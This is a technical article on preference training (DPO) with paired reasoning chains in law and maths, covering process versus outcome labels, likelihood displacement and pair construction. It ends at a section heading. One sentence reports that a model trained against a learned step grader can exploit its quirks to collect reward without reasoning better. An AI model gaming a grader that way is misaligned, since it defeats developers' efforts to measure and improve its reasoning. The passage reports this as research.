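# Training language models on preferred and dispreferred reasoning chains in specialist domains

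## What a preference pair with reasoning in it is

In preference training, a developer takes a question and two responses, marks one response as better, and updates a language model to make that response more likely relative to the other. The question and its two responses form a preference pair, and the better and worse responses are usually called "chosen" and "rejected". Developers first used the method on qualities such as tone and helpfulness. If both responses include the reasoning that leads to the answer, the same method might change how a model reasons in a field such as law, medicine or ethics.

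Current language models usually write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. The text of these steps is the reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a trace. The answer may or may not depend on the written steps, and researchers call the reasoning faithful when it does.

Preference training is one of several ways to shape a model after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies questions with good responses and training raises the probability of those responses. Training includes no worse responses for contrast, so it can also raise the probability of bad ones. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a model only on correct solutions to maths problems, the probability of incorrect solutions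 to the same problems rose almost as much as that of correct ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. It may also be an ordinary program that checks a numerical answer or runs a test on code, in which case researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

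Preference pairs are practical because, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, people and models can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Comparison also works where there is no single right answer to check against. Where there is one, a developer can build pairs automatically by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. This takes little effort but has a flaw when applied to reasoning.

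### One question, three chains

Two companies sign a contract on 1 February 2018. One breaches it on 1 March 2019, and the other files a claim on 1 June 2024. The governing law gives a claimant six years from the breach to sue, which is called the limitation period. Is the claim in time? Here are three chains a model might write.

| Chain | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | The period runs from the breach on 1 March 2019. Six years takes it to 1 March 2025. The filing date is earlier than that. | In time |
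| Signature chain | The period runs from signature on 1 February 2018. Six years takes it to 1 February 2024. The filing date is later than that. | Out of time |
| Grace-year chain | The period runs from signature on 1 February 2018. Six years takes it to 1 February 2024. Written contracts carry a year of grace, so the deadline is 1 February 2025. The filing date is earlier than that. | In time |

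The grace year does not exist. The model made it up, and it happens to rescue the answer.

An outcome label is based only on a response's final answer, so it marks both the sound chain and the grace-year chain as correct. A process label is based on the reasoning steps, and it marks the grace-year chain as wrong at its first step.

Building pairs by outcome can do more harm than missing a distinction. Suppose a developer who builds pairs this way draws the grace-year chain and the signature chain. The grace-year chain becomes the chosen response. The two chains are word for word the same down to 1 February 2024 and then differ in the invented rule and the conclusion it permits, so the developer has labelled an invention as the improvement.

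The grace-year chain reaches the right answer on these facts but can give a wrong one when the facts change. If the claimant had filed on 15 February 2025, the sound chain would still give "in time", but the grace-year chain would not. If the companies had signed in February 2010 and the breach had still come in 2019, the grace-year chain would put the deadline in 2017, two years before the breach.

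### What makes reasoning domain-specific

The arithmetic in the grace-year chain is correct and the conclusion follows from the premises, so a reader who knew logic but no law would accept it. To spot the fault, a reader has to know when the limitation period starts to run and that a grace year would have to come from a statute or a court. Domain-specific reasoning here means reasoning by the rules of inference a field accepts, from the sources it treats as authoritative, while avoiding the field's typical errors.

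Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) give some real cases in *Thomson*, their paper on a model that the publisher Thomson Reuters built, partly with Imperial College London, for work in law, tax and journalism. They note that a very old precedent may still bind a court while a newer one has been displaced by a later ruling, so recency is a poor guide to authority.

One of their preference pairs concerns an English practice note on McKenzie friends, lay people who help a party without a lawyer in court. The task was to summarise the note for research into Scottish procedure. Both responses stated that the note covers only English courts. The rejected one added that judges let such helpers address the court "in exceptional circumstances", a threshold that, like the grace year, sounds like law but was invented. It also attributed to the note a case citation that the note does not contain. It scored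 0.71 for factuality, and the chosen response scored 0.94.

A second pair shows a different error. The question was which rules decide whether prosecutors have qualified immunity, a shield against being sued personally, for acts they took while directing an investigation. The rejected response instead listed rules about whether the county or the prosecutors' office could be liable. Those rules were real and came from the same judicial opinion, so a line-by-line fact-check would have found little wrong, even though the response didn't answer the question.

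Other fields have their own structure. In Chen and colleagues' example, the clinical case report, the diagnosis and the patient's other conditions guide the treatment, and the treatment drives the outcome. Such reports don't state this structure, because the doctors who write them already know it. Ethics fits the definition less well, since people disagree about the authorities themselves.

### Grading answers and grading steps

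Researchers first compared outcome and process labels in mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no effort. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One of their models learned by imitating human-written solutions step by step. Another started from five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that ended in the right number.

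The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 22.3% for the imitator and 23.5% for the model trained on answers. Human annotators then checked solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps, and found at least one in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the other model's. These figures are noisy. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if both annotators must flag an error, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one is enough, but the imitator's rate is lower in both cases.

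In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The answer-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its reasoning included the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day" and the claim that there are two days in a day.

Another result in the same study is more favourable to outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its predictions matched human step labels more often (85%) than they matched the answer labels it had learned from (77%). They suggested that this is because recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. But they warned that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to the right number. Bad reasoning is much more likely to reach the right answer on the limitation question, which has only two possible answers.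 A model that guessed at random would be right half the time, and its reasoning would then get a positive outcome label whatever it said.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more labels. Annotators marked 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels selected one of many candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its selections were correct. It beat a reward model trained on final answers, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew.

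The training sets for those two reward models differed in size and selection, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled test. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and graded identical sets of solutions in three ways: by step, by that model's overall verdict on each solution, and by checking the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size. Overall verdicts also worked better than answer checking, which they attributed to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. This is about the most direct early evidence that chains like the grace-year example do harm as training data, but it only covers graders, because Lightman and colleagues did not change the model that wrote the solutions. They also expected easy-to-check answers to become scarcer in more complex domains.

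Annotators need to understand the field to provide process labels, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step annotation as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Learned step graders are cheaper, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against one can exploit its quirks and collect reward without reasoning any better.

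### From reward models to pairs of chains

At this point, preference training meant fine-tuning a model, collecting human comparisons of its responses, fitting a reward model to those comparisons, and then running reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, updates the language model directly from the pairs with a single loss function. They tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, but not on multi-step reasoning, with models of up to six billion parameters.

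Pang and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated rounds of preference training, which worked well for general instruction following, had brought only moderate gains on reasoning benchmarks and sometimes losses. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, less than the 63.5% they got by training the model to imitate human solutions. Adding a loss term that keeps the chosen response probable raised accuracy to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

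That is a large gain from pairs of reasoning chains. However, both the labels and the measure of success, an exact match on the final answer, were based on outcomes. The experiment shows that such pairs can make a model answer correctly more often, but not whether the reasoning behind the extra correct answers was sound.

Step-DPO, also from 2024, pairs a right next step with a wrong one after a shared correct beginning. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO's developers argued that rejecting a whole solution also penalises the correct steps in it. In the signature chain, adding six years to a date and comparing the result with the filing date are both valid steps, but a pair that rejects the whole chain penalises them along with the wrong starting point.

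### Where the method stands in 2026

*WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical current recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that, roughly, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment against a program. The open model families Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through the three stages in that order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

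The middle stage is optional, and *Olmo 3* (2025) noted that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had left it out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from fine-tuning to verifiable rewards, because a program could check the response to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) did use preference training, but through a reward model, so that the training signal would apply to the model's current outputs.

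DPO's main handicap is that its preference pairs are ordinarily fixed before training starts. Pan, Liang and Lin write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that DPO is stable and needs little compute, but that fixed pairs cannot adapt as the model changes. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds that DPO cannot explore, meaning it cannot try new responses and learn from the ones that work. In one controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a reinforcement learning method beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is probably the better tool when a program can check the answer and only the answer matters.

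Specialist fields often fail to meet one or both of those conditions. When Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for Thomson, programs could check whether citations were real and well formed, whether the model used its tools correctly, and which paragraphs of one ruling overruled which paragraphs of another. A language model had to judge legal reasoning, drafting and transactional work. Chen and colleagues ran two stages of DPO before the reinforcement learning and dropped separate supervised fine-tuning because, in their experience, it made models forget too much.

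To see whether the DPO stages had helped, they sampled several responses to each held-out prompt and recorded the best reward. The model scored higher after DPO than before it at every number of samples they tried. So DPO had not raised the average reward by narrowing the model to a few safe responses, which would have left reinforcement learning with less to work on. The result supports DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning, but because the test measured reward on prompts covering summaries, citations and general queries, it does not isolate any change in legal logic.

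Some recent work targets the reasoning more directly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) discarded every chain with a wrong answer and ranked the rest by the quality of their reasoning, which produced 103,000 pairs for training a reward model. Pairs built this way could rank the sound chain above the grace-year chain, which outcome labels cannot do. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used DPO to repair damage from fine-tuning, which had left its eight-billion-parameter model writing no reasoning in 64.5% of its responses. The pairs differed in the chain rather than the final answer. After training on them, the model began writing out its reasoning again and regained part of the benchmark performance it had lost.

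DPO can also make a model less accurate. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports this outcome for pairs that set a strong model's reasoning chains against a much weaker model's, even though the training converged normally. The developers did not see the problem when they applied the same recipe to a model of more conventional design. They traced it to settings that spread work across the first model's specialised sub-networks. With those settings switched off, DPO improved the quality of responses and preserved the model's reasoning, though the developers did not report that it improved the reasoning.

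## What the training rule does to a chain of reasoning

DPO's loss can fall steadily while the chosen response becomes less likely, and the formula shows how. For a question $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } d(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

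Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy made before training starts. The log-ratio $d(y)$ is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The chosen response's lead is its log-ratio minus that of the other response. The margin $m$ is this lead multiplied by $\beta$, a constant the developer sets. The logistic function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

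Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the reinforcement learning objective it replaces, in which $\beta$ scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The optimal model under that objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Estimating $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation because it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels in $r_w - r_l$.

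Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training brings the log-ratios to +2 for the chosen chain and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen chain is then about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected chain about 1/20 as likely. The lead is 5, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474. If the log-ratios were −4 and −9 instead, the lead and the loss would be the same, but the chosen chain would be about 1/55 as likely as before training.

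Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. This weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.038 at a margin of 0.5. Because the same network produces both responses, an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

### How much of the push lands on the chain

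A model writes its chain $c$ first and then its answer $a$, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

$$\pi(c, a \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the response's log-ratio is the chain's log-ratio plus the answer's. Each of these is a sum over tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time.

Suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens, 380 in the chain and 20 in the answer, and training makes every token half a percent more likely. Each token then adds about 0.005 to the log-ratio, so the chain contributes +1.9 and the answer +0.1, for the total of +2 in the example above. The chain accounts for 95% of the change, even though the probability of each token has barely changed.

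Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, measured responses from three reasoning models and found that chains made up 55% to 64% of the tokens. Chain tokens were also harder to predict, with an average negative log-probability 1.15 to 1.73 times that of answer tokens. Together, these figures put the chain's share of a response's total log-probability at roughly 58% to 75%. The share would be higher for a question with an answer as short as "in time".

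This holds whatever the label was based on. If a developer ranks two responses by their answers alone, most of the training update still applies to reasoning that nobody graded.

### When the chosen chain becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement for what happens in the −4 and −9 case, where the loss falls but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

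Their smallest experiment used one prompt and one-token responses. When they trained the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. They attribute this to the geometry of the vectors that represent tokens in the model. The update raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point along the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two words share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes much of what they share, so the remaining vector can point towards "Yes".

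The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Instead of rising, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

A similarity score computed from the model's internal states predicted which pairs caused the most displacement, but the number of edits between the two texts did not. Training on only the 5% least similar pairs prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than training on all the pairs with an added term that rewards the chosen response's probability, the remedy Pang and colleagues used for maths. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, since DPO usually works there.

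The problem looks worse for reasoning. Two chains about the same legal claim share dates, parties and most of their vocabulary, so paired chains tend to be similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also points out that only a few responses to a maths or reasoning question are correct, so displaced probability has fewer correct responses to move to. It could still move to a sound chain that is worded differently, which would do no harm.

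*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in one set of DPO experiments, pushing down responses that were already unlikely moved probability onto the single most likely response. Nearly all other responses became less likely, including the chosen ones. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. It is worrying for a specialist domain because a developer usually starts training to correct the model's poor default reasoning. If the default is to count a limitation period from the date of signature, squeezing could entrench it.

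There is some direct evidence that displacement reduces accuracy on long chains. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs meant to shorten its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.3% with plain DPO, but rose to 55.8% with the same pairs and an added likelihood term. They report that plain DPO had lowered the probability of both responses. The model trained with the added term wrote slightly shorter correct solutions than the plain DPO model, so shorter reasoning doesn't explain the loss.

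### Sound steps in rejected chains

DPO applies each response's single label to every token, so it penalises the sound steps in a rejected chain along with the bad one. If the sound chain from the limitation example is chosen and the signature chain is rejected, DPO lowers the probability of the date arithmetic in the signature chain and raises the probability of the same operations in the sound chain.

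When two responses begin with exactly the same tokens, however, those tokens contribute the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the subtraction. In a pair that ranks the grace-year chain above the signature chain, the mistake about the starting date is in the shared opening, so training does not directly make it more or less likely. Training directly affects only the invented year of grace and the conclusion drawn from it.

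In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and scores each against the group's average. They sampled eight solutions to each maths problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. For each problem, they reset the model, made a single update and checked how the probability of the correct solutions had changed. It often barely rose, and sometimes it fell. It usually rose much more when they removed the penalties on wrong solutions. The worst-affected problems had wrong solutions that were nearly right, or that reached the right answer in the wrong format.

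However, removing the penalties altogether lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. Penalising wrong solutions evidently helps the model learn, even though the penalty also applies to the sound steps in them.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tried to keep the useful part of the penalty within DPO. For every token in a rejected response, they estimated whether lowering its probability would work against the chosen responses, and weakened the penalty where it would. At an ordinary setting of $\beta$, the average over 11 benchmarks rose only from 41.0 with plain DPO to 42.0, and the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 33.3 to 29.8.

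Their more telling result came from lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference. Plain DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. The reweighted version averaged 47.8 at 0.002, higher than plain DPO at any setting. Random weights with the same average did worse, so a weaker overall penalty does not explain the gain. Damage to sound tokens seems to be a large part of why DPO breaks models at low $\beta$, although these pairs covered general instructions as well as reasoning. Developers can also address the problem by building pairs that differ at a single step.

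### What length does to the sum

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a longer response's log-ratio has more terms. Suppose training adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response and subtracts 0.01 from each token in a 600-token rejected one. The log-ratios are +2 and −6. The rejected response accounts for three-quarters of the difference between them, purely because it is longer.

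In extreme cases, a bad chain can contain so many penalised tokens that it dominates the update. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes an incorrect response that drifted into a long run of nonsense during reinforcement learning. Length is also linked to displacement. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with a longer rejected response tended to score higher on their similarity measure.

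Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. In the example, the averages are +0.01 and −0.01, so the two responses count equally. The lead shrinks to 0.02, and developers compensate with a larger $\beta$. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses $\beta = 5$, as does the Olmo recipe that *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces.

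The weight on each token is then 5 divided by the response's length: 0.1 in a response of 50 tokens, 0.01 in one of 500 and 0.001 in one of 5,000. Long chains no longer count for more than short ones, but each step in a long chain, including the one that went wrong, counts for less. The chain's share of the response's training signal stays the same, because the division reduces the weight on chain and answer tokens by the same factor.

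Normalisation also stops identical openings from cancelling when the two responses differ in length. If the chosen response is longer, each shared token weighs less in it than in the rejected response, so the net effect is to lower that token's probability. Choosing the grace-year chain over the shorter signature chain would therefore make the mistaken starting date slightly less likely. This is the right direction, but only because the chains differ in length, not because the date is wrong in law. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) avoids the issue by leaving shared opening tokens out of the loss.

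It is unclear whether length normalisation helps DPO. An appendix to *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a length-normalised method with no reference model, reports that adding normalisation to DPO brought a significant gain only where the training data had a strong length bias. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), normalisation significantly hurt DPO's results. Both tests measured the quality of chat responses, so they don't settle whether normalisation helps with reasoning chains thousands of tokens long.

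### Noise from sampled chains

Zhu and colleagues assume that the preference is about the final answer and that the chain is a means to it. Under that assumption, the ideal loss would compare the total probability of each answer, summed over every chain that could lead to it. There are far too many chains to compute this, so in practice developers sample one chain with each answer and use the probability of the chain and answer together. The gradient therefore depends on which chains they happen to draw.

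Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses to each question with reasoning on and five with it off. With reasoning on, the variance of the log-probability was 10.2 times as high for a seven-billion-parameter model, 3.7 times as high for a smaller one, and only 1.2 times as high for a newer eight-billion-parameter model. The problem is therefore more serious for some models than others.

Their remedy, bias-variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO), mixes two gradients:

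$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{trace}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{empty}}$$

The first gradient comes from ordinary DPO on pairs of chains with answers, and the second from DPO on pairs that the model wrote with an empty chain. The second has no noise from chain sampling, but it is biased because it ignores reasoning. Mixing the two multiplies the variance due to chain sampling by $\alpha^2$, a quarter at $\alpha = 0.5$. Zhu and colleagues proved that the best choice of $\alpha$ gives an expected squared error no larger than that of either gradient alone, but they simply set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the experiments.

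Training used general conversational prompts, and a reward model ranked the responses by their final answers. The table gives two measures, both taken with reasoning switched on. The first is the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model. The second is the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Measure | Before | DPO | BVPO |
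|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Arena-Hard | 4.4 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| | Maths | 44.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| 7 billion | Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| | Maths | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | Arena-Hard | 65.4 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| | Maths | 74.7 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

BVPO beat DPO in every row, but in maths it gained only about one point over DPO. The largest improvement was 4.0 points, for the smallest model, and most of that came from DPO alone. BVPO also trains on a second set of pairs, written without reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from reducing noise.

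A more basic problem for specialist reasoning is that a good chain and a bad one can reach the same answer. Suppose a lawyer prefers the sound chain to the grace-year chain. Both end in "in time", so a loss that compared only the total probabilities of the answers would compare an answer with itself and teach the model nothing. The lawyer's label reflects only the variation between chains, which BVPO treats as noise. The method makes sense for improving a reasoning model's answers without damaging its reasoning, but it is an odd choice for changing that reasoning.

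### Chain, answer or both

Because the log-ratio splits into a chain part and an answer part, a developer can apply the loss to the whole response, the chain only or the answer only. In *HiPO*, Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison that included all three. They took pairs of answers from Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one as a restated question, a set of reasoning steps and a final answer. They then trained two models with the loss on different parts. The figures below are percentage-point changes in average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

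| Where the loss applies | What it trains directly | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain and answer | Both, in proportion to their tokens | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Chain only | Which reasoning the model writes | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Answer only | Which answer it gives after a particular chain | −6.5 | −2.1 |

Answer-only training did worst on both models. The evidence for an advantage from chain-only training is much weaker. Llama's gain comes entirely from an 11-point jump on AIME 2024, and its average over the other four benchmarks fell. The whole-response runs also used the original text rather than GPT-4.1's rewrites, so they differ from the other runs in data as well as in where the loss applies. Training Qwen only on the restated question raised its average by 4.5 points, more than training it on the reasoning did, which makes it hard to attribute the gains to better logic.

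Answer-only training carries a risk that doesn't depend on these numbers. The signature chain's answer, "out of time", follows from its premises. If that chain is rejected and the loss covers only the answer, training makes the model less likely to draw a valid conclusion from the reasoning it has just written, and doesn't directly correct the false premise. Over many such pairs, this could make the model's answers depend less on its reasoning, which would make the reasoning less faithful. Chain-only training targets the premise and leaves that dependence alone, but it relies on the model to draw the right conclusion once the reasoning is sound.

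## Where pairs of whole chains come from

Most developers make pairs without paying experts to write a good and a bad chain for every question. They sort a model's own chains by final answer, damage good chains to make bad ones, or assume that a stronger model's chain or a longer chain is the better of two. These methods are cheap because nobody has to compare the two chains, but each one mislabels some chains for the same reason.

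### Sorting chains by final answer

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Pang et al., 2024) sorted solutions by their final answers in a repeating loop. In each round, the current model generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, or roughly 225,000 in total. A program separated each problem's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, and drawing ten pairs per problem gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering. Problems the model always solved were dropped, while the human-written solution served as the preferred one for problems it never solved. The model then trained on these pairs and generated the solutions for the next round.

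The loss was DPO plus a term that rewards the chosen response's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. Pang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. In each round, the reference model was the previous round's model.

Adding this term raised first-round accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%, even though its weight is small. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on the chosen response's log-probability. For a 200-token response, the added term's weight is 1/200, or 0.005, a tenth as much. The term probably helps because DPO raises the chosen chain's probability and lowers the rejected chain's, and these effects largely cancel when the chains are alike, while nothing opposes the added term. The term also keeps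 its full weight as the margin grows and DPO's effect weakens.

The term mattered even more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Plain DPO barely changed accuracy, which went from 12.5% to 12.4%. With the added term, accuracy rose to 17.7% after one round and 20.8% after three. The combined loss is now a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the one-line setting for it in TRL, a widely used training library.

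Generating new pairs each round helped more than adding pairs from the same model. On GSM8K, doubling the number of first-round pairs raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds added 3.1 and 0.5 points. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that DPO performed much worse on fixed pairs than on pairs continually generated by the current model, but that updating the generating model only occasionally closed most of the gap. The comparison included tasks with no checkable answer.

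The loop also yields fewer pairs over time, because the model makes fewer mistakes to learn from as it improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random in later rounds, hoping to get more wrong answers.

The characteristic flaw of sorting chains by their final answers is that bad reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. Pang and colleagues point out that a random guess on a four-option ARC question is right a quarter of the time, so some preferred chains must contain bad reasoning. They judged the method robust to this because accuracy on the harder ARC questions still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%, but that accuracy also includes correct answers reached by luck.

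Unsound chains tend to be chosen more often when a question has fewer possible answers. As a rough calculation, suppose a model reasons soundly in 6 of 30 chains on the limitation question, and the other 24 split evenly between the two possible answers. The winning set then holds 18 chains, 12 of them unsound, so two-thirds of the pairs would have an unsound chain like the grace-year one as the chosen response. With four possible answers the share would be a half, and with a numerical answer that unsound reasoning rarely reaches, it would be close to zero.

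Developers use the method on questions with two possible answers. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that judges actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action. Its developers sampled five responses per example, sorted them by verdict and got 559 pairs from 880 examples. They did not grade the explanations separately and acknowledge that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

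One remedy is to select the rejected chain from those that reach the correct answer. *CoME* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, scores the quality of intermediate steps separately. When every sampled chain leads to the right action, the chosen response is a high-scoring chain and the rejected one is a chain with invalid steps. This could rank the sound chain above the grace-year chain, but in law the step score would have to detect an invented rule.

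### Damaging a good chain

If a developer already has good chains, a program can make the bad ones. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) did this one step at a time with the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The prompt held the question and the solution so far, the chosen response was the next human-written step, and the rejected response was a faulty step in its place. The 7,473 solutions average 4.57 steps, which gave about 34,000 good steps.

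Lahlou and colleagues made the faulty steps in two ways. The first, digit corruption, replaces each digit in the good step with a random one and leaves every other character unchanged. This takes almost no compute, and a developer can repeat it to get several bad versions of one step. The second uses a smaller, weaker model to generate the next step. Its mistakes are more natural, but the model is often right, and training on the pair then penalises a valid step. A version of DPO designed for unreliable labels didn't help, so they corrupted the digits in the weak model's steps as well.

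The table shows accuracy for Falcon2-11B, the main model they trained. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and all the training data came from GSM8K.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the good steps | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| Then DPO, digits corrupted | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| Then DPO, steps from Llama-7B with digits corrupted | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
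| Then DPO, steps from Gemma-2B with digits corrupted | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |

The crude method did best at maths. GSM8K accuracy reached 59.3% with three corrupted versions of each step, and AQuA accuracy reached 37.4% when the training data came from AQuA. Lahlou and colleagues report these as gains of 8.47% and 18.73%, which are relative to the starting scores and equal 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points.

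Digit corruption also raised the score on a task of joining the last letters of words, from 16.7% to 18.7%. Lahlou and colleagues take the gains on AQuA and this task as a sign that the training instils reasoning skills. The evidence is weak, because AQuA has 254 test questions and the gain from GSM8K training amounts to nine more right answers. Rejecting random digits may instead train a model to copy and calculate carefully, which helps with sums and with joining letters but does little for science questions. Digit corruption alone never added as much as a point on ARC, even when Lahlou and colleagues tripled the GSM8K data or trained on AQuA instead. The best ARC score, 77.7%, came from mixing corrupted human steps with corrupted steps from Llama-7B.

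Lahlou and colleagues write that a rejected step should ideally be almost correct, or contain an error that a person or a model might really make. Random digits rarely meet that standard. In the limitation example, digit corruption might turn "1 March 2025" into "7 March 4831", and only about one corrupted year in a hundred would still begin with 20. A model could reject the others without knowing any law. The important mistake is counting from signature rather than breach. Scrambling digits will almost never produce it, because it depends on which event the chain picks, so a legal version of the method would have to corrupt the rule itself.

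The method also depends on a stock of good chains. GSM8K came with human-written solutions, but most specialist fields have nothing like it.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

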